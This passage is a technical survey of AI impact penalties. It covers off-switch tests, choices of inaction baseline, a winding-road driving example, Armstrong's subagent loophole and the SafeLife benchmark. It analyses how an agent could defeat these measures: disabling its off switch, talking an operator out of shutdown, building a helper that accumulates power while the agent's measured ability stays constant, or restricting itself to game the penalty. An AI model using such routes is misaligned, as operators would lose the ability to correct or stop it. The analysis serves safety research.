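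The results did not depend on the exact length of the rollouts, provided they were long enough to include the relevant events. The discount factor mattered more for the model-free agent. At low values, the agent's auxiliary Q-values depended heavily on its immediate surroundings, so it was penalised substantially just for moving. In Options, it performed best with a discount factor of about 0.996, and values closer to 1 required more training.

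The relative reachability agent differed from AUP in its baseline, its treatment of gains, its auxiliary goals and its weight, so its two failures don't show that reachability is a worse measure. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The thesis leaves this agent out of the table and states the expectation as fact. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, relative reachability with those two choices did well in the Box, Vase and Sushi worlds, which supports part of that expectation.

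### A second set of off-switch results

Krakovna and colleagues also tested their penalties in the off-switch world. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic world, and this one was not deterministic. The table compares their results for relative reachability and attainable utility with those of Turner and colleagues.

| Baseline and changes that count | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
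|---|---|---|
| Starting state, losses only | leaves the switch alone | no result |
| Starting state, gains and losses | leaves the switch alone | disables it |
| Inaction, losses only | disables it | disables it |
| Inaction, gains and losses | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | no result | disables it |
| Stepwise inaction, gains and losses | no result | leaves the switch alone |

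According to both papers, an agent with an inaction baseline disables its off switch if the penalty counts only losses of power. The agent has lost no power compared with an agent that is off, so the penalty is zero whatever its weight.

The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. The penalty weight, $\lambda$, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.67 and report that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, where an agent also stops finishing its tasks. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight weights by the hidden score. In this world, a weight so high that the agent never finishes its task gives the best possible outcome, so their procedure could have selected such a weight,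 which would make their starting-state result weaker than it looks.

The effect of counting gains also depends on how the designer represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains did not have the same effect in another off-switch test, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

### What the off-switch test leaves out

Turner and colleagues conclude that AUP agents seem significantly easier to correct. Their evidence comes from a tiny world in which the agent has a perfect model and only one way to resist. A more capable agent might hide, talk its operator out of pressing the button, or hand its work to a second machine that stays on.

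The shutdown in the test is also certain and only two steps away. If it came after the nine-step rollout ended, the agent would still be on in both futures that the program compares. The agent could then disable the switch in advance with almost no penalty, which rollouts were meant to prevent.

Longer rollouts would not solve this if the shutdown depends on the agent's behaviour. An operator usually switches a robot off because it is doing something wrong, such as painting vases the wrong colour. In a rollout of no-ops the robot isn't painting anything, so the operator has no reason to switch it off. The robot stays on with or without a working switch, so the penalty for disabling the switch before starting to paint is small. AUP protects a shutdown that is already coming, but may not protect the operator's ability to order one later.

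### Later doubts

Some researchers doubted early on that such penalties would help with the main problems of AI alignment. The forum question *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka's comments on a grant for Turner. Habryka thought the work very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on those problems, and said other researchers he had spoken to agreed. He supported the grant because he approved of Turner's general approach to research, and added that some people whose judgment he trusted were excited about the work.

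By 2021, Turner had become less hopeful about using AUP to control very capable AI. He told AXRP that even with a perfect measure of impact, developers would still have to choose how much impact to allow, and that competition would push them to allow a little more each time. With many developers choosing independently, he expected someone to allow too much. He also said that the approach doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on.

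Turner says in his thesis that he has no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. He presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and argues separately that a very intelligent agent would probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with human ones. His doubts were mainly about such agents. In the same interview, he described a more modest use for the research, which is to give designers an easy way to stop a robot from breaking things while it does its job.

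## The car on a winding road: what counts as doing nothing

In the off-switch test, an agent that does nothing lets the shutdown happen, which is what the designer wants. But if a driver does nothing for a few seconds, the car leaves the road, so a penalty that compares each action with a no-op is comparing it with a crash. Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for and what "doing nothing" means, and how serious the problem is depends on both.

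### The case for the no-op

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline only to filter out what would have happened anyway, such as the human eating the sushi. In their view, the baseline doesn't have to be safe or useful, and it isn't a model of good behaviour for the agent to stay close to.

A no-op suits this purpose because it doesn't depend on the task. A designer can use the same one for a robot that carries boxes and for a program that removes computer viruses. A no-op also requires no judgement about what ought to happen. When the commenter adamShimi asked for a baseline that included such a judgement, Vika (Krakovna) replied that this would usually require human input specific to each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

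*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* starts from the opposite requirement, that the baseline should be a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. For a cleaning robot, both views lead to the same baseline, since standing still breaks nothing. They lead to different baselines for machines that need continuous control. On a highway, doing nothing probably ends in a crash, so a no-op may describe the default correctly and still be a poor reference for careful driving.

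The argument from causes is also weaker on a highway. The sushi would reach the human even if the agent didn't exist, but the car is on the highway and moving fast only because the agent drove it, so the agent has helped cause the crash that follows a no-op.

### Two meanings of inaction

A no-op switches the agent off for one time step, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever turns the system on. The difference hardly matters in a gridworld, because the vase stays where it is whether the agent is idle or absent.

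In other settings, the difference between an agent that does nothing and one that was never turned on can matter a great deal. A footnote in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. An idle robot may block a doorway, for example. People also act differently when they have no machine to rely on. If a car's owner never turns on the automatic driver, she probably drives the car herself. A no-op therefore leaves nobody driving, while in Armstrong and Levinstein's event, where the agent is never turned on, a competent human is driving.

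A Markov decision process normally has one table of transition probabilities for each action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds another table for the world in which nobody deploys the agent. In one of its examples, an AI player may join a human who is building a city in the computer game Minecraft. Doing nothing is one of the AI player's actions, but an idle player still occupies a cell of the grid. In the world without the agent, there is no AI player and the human goes on building.

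Inaction is harder to compute when it means that nobody deployed the system. A program already needs a model of what its surroundings do next to simulate a no-op, and here it must also predict how people would have managed without the system.

Armstrong and Levinstein also argued for comparing probabilities instead of single imagined histories. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* builds on this by suggesting a comparison between $p(s_t \mid A)$, the probability of a state given the agent's actions $A$, and $p(s_t \mid B)$, its probability given the baseline's actions $B$. Both probabilities average over disturbances unrelated to the agent, such as weather and traffic, so a gust of wind in one history adds nothing to the penalty. The paper reported no known method that did this as of 2021.

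### The coffee and the crash

The 2019 paper by Krakovna and colleagues includes the winding road example among its directions for further work. An agent is driving a car with coffee in it along a road where a no-op at any point would lead to a crash. Because the crash would spill the coffee in the baseline, the agent is not penalized for spilling it.

A calculation not in the paper shows that the problem can be worse. Suppose the road has ten bends, one per time step, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching the end. There are two auxiliary goals, a whole car and a full cup, each worth 1 while the agent can still achieve it and 0 once it can't. The deviation is the average change in the two values. The agent can steer gently at every bend, jerk the wheel at the first bend and spill the coffee, or do nothing and crash. The table gives the agent's total reward minus penalties for each option.

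| Behaviour | Stepwise, losses only, any $\beta$ | Stepwise, losses and gains, $\beta=1$ | Stepwise, losses and gains, $\beta=6$ | Stepwise, losses and gains, $\beta=12$ | Car never left the garage, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive gently | 50 | 40 | −10 | −70 | 50 |
| Spill the coffee, then drive on | 50 | 45 | 20 | −10 | 45 |
| Do nothing and crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the penalty counts only losses relative to the imagined wreck, the agent is indifferent between a full cup and a spilled one. If the penalty also counts gains, the agent does better by spilling the coffee, because an intact car with an empty cup differs from the wreck in only one way, while an intact car with a full cup differs in two.

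Raising the penalty weight makes the agent's behaviour worse. Above $\beta = 10$, its best plan is to crash, because only crashing avoids the penalty. If a designer followed Turner and colleagues' advice to start with a high weight and lower it, the car would crash in the first trial.

These figures assume that a single no-op takes the car off the road. If a time step lasts a tenth of a second, one no-op only moves the car slightly off its line, and the agent can still steer back. Both goals then remain reachable in the baseline, and the agent is penalized correctly for spilling the coffee. But a stepwise penalty also needs inaction rollouts to detect delayed effects, and the car crashes in these rollouts. They simulate the real car and the baseline car without a driver until both leave the road. If the program compares the cars after that, both are wrecked whatever the agent did, so the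 penalty is zero for every action.

The weighted average over later times that Krakovna and colleagues use preserves part of the price. If both cars would stay on the road for another 20 steps, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss of the coffee counts as

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18,$$

compared with 1 in a parked car.

### The car that never left the garage

The problem affects the stepwise baseline most because it restarts from the previous state, in which the car is always moving during a journey. The inaction baseline starts only once. If the journey began in a garage, ten no-ops leave the car there undamaged and the coffee unspilled. As the last column of the table shows, the agent can then drive gently without a penalty, but it is penalized for spilling the coffee or crashing.

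This depends on where the episode begins. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes an agent that takes over from a human while the car is already moving. No-ops from that starting state also end in a crash, so in the calculation above the inaction baseline would give the same totals as the stepwise one. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline avoids the problem because it assumes the automatic driver was never switched on, in which case the human would have kept driving.

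### An argument about other drivers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Krakovna argued about a similar case in the comments on *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode on which Shah was a guest. They started by asking when people feel that something has had an impact on them. Shah answered that news feels like an impact when it changes how good we expect our future to be, so the natural point of comparison is the situation just before the news.

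Krakovna thought that this measured the total impact on a person from all sources. She imagined a crowded bus ride during which one passenger steps on her foot and another steals her wallet. To find out what the first passenger did to her, she would use the stepwise comparison and imagine that he alone had done nothing. Her foot would be fine, but her wallet would still be gone.

Shah proposed a different reference, which is what the affected person expected the other person to do. On the bus, this gives the same answer as comparing with doing nothing, because we don't usually expect a particular stranger to step on our foot or rob us, but in traffic the answers differ. If the reference is doing nothing, Shah said, we compare the other drivers with drivers who have fallen into a coma. There would be accidents everywhere and a huge traffic jam, so the other drivers have an enormous impact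 on us just by continuing to drive. If the reference is what we expect, normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who passes out and causes an accident has a large one.

Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline had problems and withdrew her claim that it was the natural choice. She now made that claim only for inaction in general, and compared the other driver with one who had never left the garage. She added that using the driver in the garage as the baseline encourages offsetting, and left open whether any baseline could satisfy every sensible requirement.

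Shah then asked when the inaction is supposed to begin. A reinforcement learning episode has a clear start, but a human life has no such point, and he expected AI researchers to stop relying on episodes eventually. He added that if every car stayed in its garage, the roads would always be empty, so we would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles per hour. This objection seems weaker than his first. If we take away one driver at a time, as Krakovna did with the bus passengers, traffic hardly changes. But a single unconscious driver in the next lane would still cause a crash, so Shah's case against the stepwise comparison holds even when we consider one driver at a time.

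Krakovna pointed out that Shah's own proposal also requires imagining a world that did not happen, and that it needs a great deal of information from people, who may not know what they expected. Even when someone's behaviour surprises her, she said, she often feels that she should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to turn the idea into code. He had meant it as an account of what people find impactful, and had no firm view on what a penalty should use. If the proposal were used as a penalty, an agent that behaved badly often enough would no longer be penalised for it, because people would learn to expect the bad behaviour.

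### Other defaults

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road might be a better baseline for the car. In the ten-bend calculation with $\beta = 1$, gentle driving would incur no penalty, and the agent would lose half a point, once, for spilling the coffee. They add that such a baseline can be hard to define independently of the task. A kitchen robot has no road to follow, so the designer loses one of the main advantages of the no-op, which is that it doesn't depend on the task.

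Experts could also write a policy they know is safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a deliberately "dumber" policy and comparing each of the agent's actions with what that policy would do. The dumber policy would encode what normally happens, and the agent would try to improve on it.

Doing nothing could also mean handing over to a human. Marklund and colleagues report a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can delegate any decision to a person. She judged an agent's performance against the expected performance of one that always delegates. A side-effect penalty could in principle use always delegating as its baseline policy.

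Each of these defaults requires different knowledge:

| Default | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|
| No-op | which command amounts to doing nothing |
| Follow the road | where the road is and what staying on it involves |
| Safe policy written by experts | which manoeuvre is safe in every state the car may get into |
| Simpler trained policy | what normal driving looks like, from examples or a reward |
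| Hand over to a human | what the human would do, and whether one is awake and ready |
| What people expected | what the people affected had in mind |

The agent incurs no penalty for harm that the default policy would also cause. If the default policy takes every corner too fast, the agent can do the same without a penalty. The designer therefore has to provide a good default policy, which for driving means supplying much of the knowledge about safe behaviour that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

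*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* warns that writing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and is not always feasible. It regards the design of safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties there. Fabian Schimpf and Lukas Fluri later came to a similar conclusion about side-effect methods in general. In a post for the research programme AI Safety Camp, they set out three requirements for real-world use and argued that current methods do not yet satisfy them.

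### When no action means "nothing"

The gridworlds in these experiments let the agent stay where it is for a step. Many real machines have no such clearly neutral command. For a car, doing nothing might mean letting go of the controls or keeping them as they are. In the red-light example, the car keeps a constant speed after a no-op and hits the pedestrian. If a no-op meant taking the foot off the accelerator, the car would slow down and might stop in time. A robot arm that cuts the power to its motors may drop what it is holding, while an arm that holds still has to keep its motors working against gravity.

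Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the right baseline policy may not be obvious in many settings. Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of switching the agent off is hard to express as a policy in an environment without a no-op action. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper assumes that someone has supplied the policy and leaves the choice to later work.

An agent can't always safely learn what happens when it does nothing. In the 2020 experiments, the agent assumed that a no-op changed nothing in any state where it had not yet tried one. With a stepwise penalty on a winding road, this would mean a baseline in which the car stays where it is on the bend and the coffee stays in the cup. The agent would be penalized for spilling the coffee, but only because its model was wrong. Once it had tried a no-op at speed and crashed, the baseline would include the crash and the spilled coffee, so the agent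 would no longer be penalized for the spill.

Random actions are available in every environment, and researchers often use a randomly acting agent as a reference for performance. Marklund and colleagues expect such an agent to change very little in Minecraft and so perform only slightly below what people would achieve with no agent. They reject it as a general reference because random actions can be very damaging in other environments. A car steered at random is about as likely to leave the winding road as a car that nobody steers.

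### Harm by omission

If a person dies because the agent did nothing, the agent receives no penalty. Its action was the no-op, so the real world and the baseline world are identical. adamShimi said that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from doing nothing when nobody is killed, and asked whether impact measures account for such judgements.

Vika answered that they do not, since a death that would have happened even if nobody had deployed the agent is not part of its impact. She suspected that part of the worry came from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility. She suggested describing the event as someone dying while the agent does nothing, and asked whether the worry remained.

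This answer is reasonable when the agent is a bystander. A man who has a heart attack in a warehouse while a robot stacks boxes would have had it without the robot. A designer who wants the robot to call for help can make that part of its task.

The answer works less well when the agent has taken someone's place. Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of a ward at night and sends the nurse home. A patient falls out of bed, the agent does nothing, and the patient dies. Under either no-op baseline, the death adds nothing to the penalty, because an idle agent would not have helped either. But the nurse would have been there if the hospital had never deployed the agent, so the death is part of the agent's impact by Krakovna's own comparison with a world without the agent. Changing the verb does not help, since the patient died because the hospital replaced the nurse.

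The hospital could add helping patients who fall to the agent's task, but it would then have to list everything else the nurse did without instructions, such as noticing a smell of smoke or a door left open. Side-effect penalties were meant to save designers from writing such lists, but a penalty based on no-ops covers only harm the agent does by acting.

### Inaction as a measure of value

Marklund and colleagues use the world without the agent for a different purpose, to define when an agent's performance is catastrophic rather than disappointing. Their baseline value, $V_{\text{base}}$, is the expected discounted reward, under the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm, but not necessarily caused a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline.

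To measure how bad the harm is, they add an orthogonal value, $V_{\text{orth}}$. This is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what the designer wants, such as a Minecraft world in which every block is random. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta\,V_{\text{orth}} + (1-\eta)\,V_{\text{base}}.$$

In the gridworld example, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of that, 4.1 comes from the good state people have already put the world in, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent with a value of 3.9 has destroyed half the value people would have had without it.

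Some side-effect penalties apply to improvements as well as damage, whereas Marklund and colleagues ask whether the designer is better or worse off. Under their definition, driving gently round every bend doesn't count as harm just because the outcome differs from a crash. The patient's death does count, because the nurse would still be there in a world without the agent. But the calculation requires the designer's true reward function, which side-effect penalties are meant to make unnecessary. Researchers can therefore use the definition to analyse what a badly specified agent might do, but a designer who could write down the true reward function would give it to the agent directly.

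## The helper agent: acting through another machine

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, whatever happens around it. This removes its reason to interfere, but it leaves a loophole because the agent can build a second machine and do nothing while that machine acts. Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed one of the first side-effect penalties with Levinstein, described this loophole in a series of forum posts in early 2020. The agent builds a helper, which Armstrong calls a subagent, programs it to do the task, and from then on takes only no-ops. The helper is active in both the real state and the baseline state, so the two are identical at every step, and the penalty stays at zero while the helper does whatever the task rewards.

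The agent can therefore incur a penalty only while it is building the helper, so the argument depends on whether it can keep that penalty small.

### The robot and the teleporters

*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* works through an example in a very long corridor. The robot's task is to press a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting, so the robot's attainable utility rises as it approaches a teleporter.

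At the start, the robot is two moves from a teleporter. With a heavy penalty, it walks down the corridor in a slight zigzag, always keeping two moves away, and its attainable utility never changes. The designer wants this behaviour. But if parts for a helper are nearby, the robot can do better.

These figures are illustrative and do not come from the post. Suppose the blue button gives 1 point, the discount factor is 0.99 and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 100. The walk takes 100 turns and building a helper takes 20. The helper waits for two turns, walks to a teleporter in two more, and jumps to the blue button in one more.

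| Behaviour | Turns until the button is pressed | Discounted reward | Discounted penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot teleports | 3 | 0.97 | 1.94 | −0.97 |
| Robot walks | 100 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Robot builds a helper that teleports | 25 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

The penalty successfully keeps the robot away from the teleporters, but the world ends up with a teleporting machine in it anyway.

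Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, explains how the robot can avoid a penalty for building the helper. The robot assembles the helper without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the robot's best plan for reaching the red button is still to go there itself. Attainable utility depends only on that best plan, so it doesn't change.

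In a more complicated world, the helper could watch what the robot does. If the robot pursues the auxiliary goal, the helper assists or obstructs it just enough to keep the robot's attainable utility the same. Otherwise, the helper can act freely. The penalty is calculated as if the robot were about to pursue the auxiliary goal, which it never does.

A commenter asked how the robot gets any reward when the helper presses the button. Armstrong replied that the reward is given when any robot is on the button, and that if the first robot itself had to be there, the helper could carry it. The loophole would be harder to use if the task reward depended on the first robot's own work.

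Flo, who summarised the argument for the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested that it works if the auxiliary goals don't benefit from having two agents instead of one. Armstrong thought this condition was too strict. A typical helper might well make some auxiliary goals easier to achieve, but the agent only needs to find one design that doesn't.

### What rollouts can catch

The plain stepwise penalty misses a helper's actions because they are delayed effects of building it. One commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* therefore argued that we should judge the baseline together with inaction rollouts. When the robot switches the helper on, the rollout includes what the helper does next.

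The commenter proposed an auxiliary reward that would detect any helper in a world where nothing else moves. The agent gets this reward for reaching any state except the one just before the helper is created. A run of no-ops without a helper stays in that state and gets no reward, while a run with a helper gets the reward because the state changes.

In the comments on the post, Armstrong objected that this requires a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects is impossible. The commenter answered that the program only has to detect the state before the helper exists. Armstrong's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the penalty for creating the helper must also be larger than the penalty for every safe way of doing the task. The designer has to set the penalty weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, and a helper with fine control over the auxiliary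 rewards may be the useful option with the lowest penalty. The commenter agreed that this comparison matters.

Rollouts do restrict the helper, which has to preserve the robot's attainable utility throughout the simulated no-ops. Since the robot really is taking no-ops, the helper can't distinguish the simulation from reality. According to Armstrong, the stepwise baseline then works like an inaction baseline that starts when the helper is created. In the corridor, the helper would not be allowed to press the red button, but it could still gain the ability to teleport.

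This protection disappears if the rollouts simulate another policy while the baseline still uses a no-op. Suppose the simulated robot walks in circles. The designer's program then compares two futures in which the robot is circling, and the helper can behave well in both. In reality the robot stands still, so the helper can tell that it is free to act. *(In)action rollouts* suggests that even a small signal would be enough, such as extra information in the robot's action that has no effect on the outside world. Armstrong corrected his account after the commenter Gurkenglas pointed out a flaw. According to the corrected argument, designers who want to replace no-ops with a more sensible default would have to do so in both the baseline and the rollouts.

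The agent can also have an incentive to use a helper because doing so reduces repeated penalties, as the commenter who defended rollouts acknowledged. On the winding road, the agent could switch on a helper that steers, so that a no-op no longer leads to a crash. With rollouts and a penalty that counts gains, at $\beta = 1$ it would lose 1 point once, when it switches the helper on, instead of 1 point at each of the ten bends. At $\beta = 12$, it would finish with 38 points instead of −70.

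### A measure of one agent's abilities

Armstrong calls a penalty indexical if it refers to a particular agent. AUP's penalty is indexical because it depends on how well the first robot could pursue each auxiliary goal. It doesn't measure how well the helper could do so, or how much the world has changed.

A second grid in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows why this matters even with the ordinary inaction baseline. The robot starts eight moves from a red button and is penalized if its ability to reach that button rises above the starting level. To avoid the penalty, it must stay at least eight moves away and take a winding 28-move route to the blue button. A helper can take the direct route in 9 moves, so building one is worthwhile if the construction takes fewer than 19 moves and incurs no penalty.

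On the way, the helper stands next to the red button and could press it in one move. The robot is still eight moves away, so its attainable utility is the same as before. To avoid the penalty, the robot must give up some control of the helper. If the helper obeyed when the robot shouted "go south!", the robot's best plan for pressing the red button would be to shout, and its attainable utility would jump.

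The obvious correction, including the helper's abilities in the penalty, would require a program to decide which parts of the world are helpers and what each could have done. Armstrong's example is a boulder that the robot sends rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. A simple machine that can only go straight is hardly different, because its route depends on its program much as the boulder's depends on momentum.

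The helper is still under one restriction. If the only route to the blue button crosses the red one, the robot's expected auxiliary reward rises as the helper approaches, because the robot could collect that reward by waiting. So the rule "do not gain the ability to press the red button" becomes the weaker rule "do not press the red button." This is close to the penalty Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, which tracks billions of facts about the world.

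Penalties for losing ability are harder to evade. Suppose the robot is 15 moves from the red button and has to give its legs to the helper. Once the robot can't walk, its attainable utility falls from $\gamma^{15}$ to zero. An independent helper can't restore that utility, because the robot can't get the button pressed if the helper stays off it, and the one-time reward is gone if the helper presses it. The robot can avoid the penalty only by keeping enough control to order the helper onto the button.

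With a penalty on both gains and losses, the helper must keep the robot's ability at its baseline level. In the teleporter world, it could commit to teleporting the robot to the red button on request, after a suitable delay, and then take the robot apart. The robot never makes the request, but its measured ability stays the same because it could. In the extreme version, the helper encloses the original agent in a box and is programmed to obey it only in circumstances that will never arise. The penalty then applies to a powerless machine in a box, while the helper can accumulate power outside.

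If AUP counted only losses, helpers would be less of a problem, but the off switch would be unprotected.

### Which component is at fault

When Armstrong first compared measures, he concluded that attainable utility gave an incentive to build a helper and that twenty billion questions, his name for the penalty that tracks facts about the world, did not. For relative reachability, he said the incentive depended on the baseline. Krakovna replied that this comparison mixed up two separate choices, the baseline and the deviation measure. She expected attainable utility to avoid the problem with an inaction baseline, as relative reachability does, and suspected that twenty billion questions would have the problem with a stepwise baseline. She was not sure whether the stepwise baseline was the only cause or whether measures based on an agent's options also contributed.

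Armstrong's next post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, accepted her point about the baseline. He later concluded that the measure matters as well:

| Deviation measure | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline, Krakovna's expectation | Inaction baseline, Armstrong's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | helper evades the penalty | not discussed in her reply | penalty holds |
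| Relative reachability | helper evades the penalty | penalty holds | penalty holds |
| Attainable utility | helper evades the penalty | penalty holds | helper mostly evades the penalty |

The stepwise column applies to the plain comparison, or to rollouts that use a policy other than no-ops. The two researchers disagree only about attainable utility with an inaction baseline. The second grid supports Armstrong, because the robot uses a helper to take a route that the penalty keeps it from taking on its own. He adds that the result depends on whether the penalty counts gains, and that relative reachability would lose its advantage if it counted them too.

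### Paying to be less able

An agent can also lower its measured abilities without building anything. Armstrong's July 2020 post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* gives an example of this time-inconsistency, in which a robot accepts a loss to restrict itself. Such an agent can lose reward to its environment and get nothing useful in return.

The post describes another robot, whose task is to press a blue button and whose auxiliary goal is to press a red one. The robot starts seven moves from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes eight moves, passes within three moves of the red button and ends seven moves away from it. The robot never plans to press the red button, but it receives a penalty for being near it.

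Now suppose the robot can install a lock that delays southward movement, so that reaching the red button always takes at least seven turns. The short route needs no southward moves, so the lock doesn't slow the robot down. This lock is a variation on the temporary block in the post. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, the undiscounted sums of the penalties along the short route are:

| Baseline | Total penalty without the lock | Total penalty with the lock |
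|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | 0.94 | 0 |
| Inaction baseline | 0.94 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | 0.50 | 0 |

The first two baselines compare the real robot with one that stays seven moves from the red button, whose attainable utility is $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. When the real robot is three moves from the button, its attainable utility is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, so the penalty is 0.25. The penalties on the steps before and after are smaller. With the lock, the real robot's attainable utility stays at 0.48 throughout.

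If the blue button is worth 2 points and using the lock takes away half a point, a robot with an inaction baseline scores 1.06 without the lock and 1.50 with it. The robot therefore gives up half a point to prevent itself from doing something it was never going to do.

The stepwise baseline has the same fault, although the robot would give up less reward for the lock. It is penalised 0.25 for approaching the red button and another 0.25 for moving away. A commenter on the post argues more generally that any of the three baselines can create this incentive if doing the task also makes an auxiliary goal easier to achieve. The commenter adds that the incentive is sometimes useful, because an agent might choose to gain a narrow, specialised ability instead of general power.

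Building a helper is a more flexible form of the same strategy. Armstrong points out that in the grid with the 28-move route, a robot able to stop itself from turning could walk straight past the red button without a helper.

### Proposed repairs

*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* shows that describing the lock as part of the world does not remove the inconsistency. Under that description, the reward depends only on states and actions, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, and an agent that maximises such a reward is normally time-consistent. But the robot still has the same reason to install the lock. Instead of removing "south" from its list of actions, it moves into a state where "south" does nothing and the penalty is lower.

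A commenter on that post suggested that something outside the agent should calculate the penalty as if the agent had no restrictions. This would make the lock pointless, as long as the calculation ignored every restriction the agent might impose on itself. If the calculation included restrictions for which there was evidence, the agent could announce that it would never do anything with more than the minimum penalty, and the calculation might then leave out all the dangerous actions. The proposal also does little to prevent the agent from using helpers, because the robot in the corridor can still walk to a teleporter while the helper does the work.

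Other proposals change the comparison used in the penalty. In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, one reader considered deleting the no-op term from AUP, so that the penalty would depend only on how achievable an auxiliary goal is. The reader worried that the agent would then stop humans from becoming too good at that goal. Another suggestion was to use the previous state as the baseline. Armstrong answered that this would distort the penalty for rewards that change with time and would not prevent the agent from building a helper.

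The first reader doubted that a simple formula could distinguish a helper from a person. If Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, breaks a vase, responsibility depends on his age and much else, and the reader expected a robust penalty to need similar detail about the world. The reply was that responsibility is a "red herring" and that there is evidence simple measures work in complex environments. But that evidence concerns ordinary side effects and doesn't show what happens when an agent can build another agent.

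In reply to the teleporter example, Turner agreed that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power. He called this the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement and promised partial solutions in later posts.

These arguments are all theoretical. Armstrong worked through his grids by hand, without training an agent in them. The earlier experiments could not have revealed the problem, because their agents could move but could not build or program a machine. He concedes that a helper in a realistic world would have to satisfy many constraints at once, especially with a large set of auxiliary goals. But almost any useful action there would incur some penalty, so the helper would only need to reduce the total penalty. An experiment could test whether agents build helpers by giving an agent parts, a way to program them and a task it can also do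 alone, then measuring how often it builds a helper as the number of auxiliary goals grows.

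## SafeLife: the penalty in a large, changing world

The gridworlds in the first AUP experiments had a few dozen states each, and most contained only one thing for the agent to damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test. SafeLife is a computer game with billions of possible states, where patterns can grow and die by themselves and one careless walk can cause many side effects.

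### A game of living cells

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies. All other cells stay as they are.

A square block of four live cells is stable because each has three live neighbours. If one cell disappears, the gap has three live neighbours, so the block repairs itself at the next step. If two cells disappear, the remaining two have only one live neighbour each and die as well. A single cell can therefore determine whether damage heals or spreads.

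The agent walks around this grid and can create or remove a live cell next to it. In some levels it earns three points for each live cell it creates in a blue goal area, and in others one point for each red cell it removes. It loses the same number of points if its work is undone. Green cells have no effect on the reward, but they are often close to where the agent works, and a careless agent destroys them. They have the same role as the vase in earlier examples. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

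The agent also prevents the eight cells around it from dying or coming to life, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by standing beside it.

### The score and the penalty use different baselines

SafeLife's side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the world had evolved naturally for the same number of steps. In a world with spawners, natural evolution has no single outcome, so Wainwright and Eckersley run both versions of the world for about a thousand further steps and average the distribution of live cells over those steps.

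The score is the smallest total change that turns one average picture into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares counts as about 0.76, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. A perfectly safe agent scores zero, and destroying a block of four green cells adds about 4.

SafeLife's side-effect score uses an inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode, whereas AUP compares each action with a single no-op. An agent trained with AUP therefore can't get a good score just by keeping its own penalty low. If it stands idle beside a blinking green pattern and destroys it by holding some of the cells still, the stepwise penalty is zero, but the score includes the damage. Conversely, an agent that destroys a green pattern and rebuilds it before the end of the episode gets a perfect score, although AUP may penalise it for both steps.

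Wainwright and Eckersley intended the score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn that green cells matter, and a general penalty is supposed to work without that information. They regarded the choice of a training baseline as an unsolved problem.

### One number as the auxiliary reward

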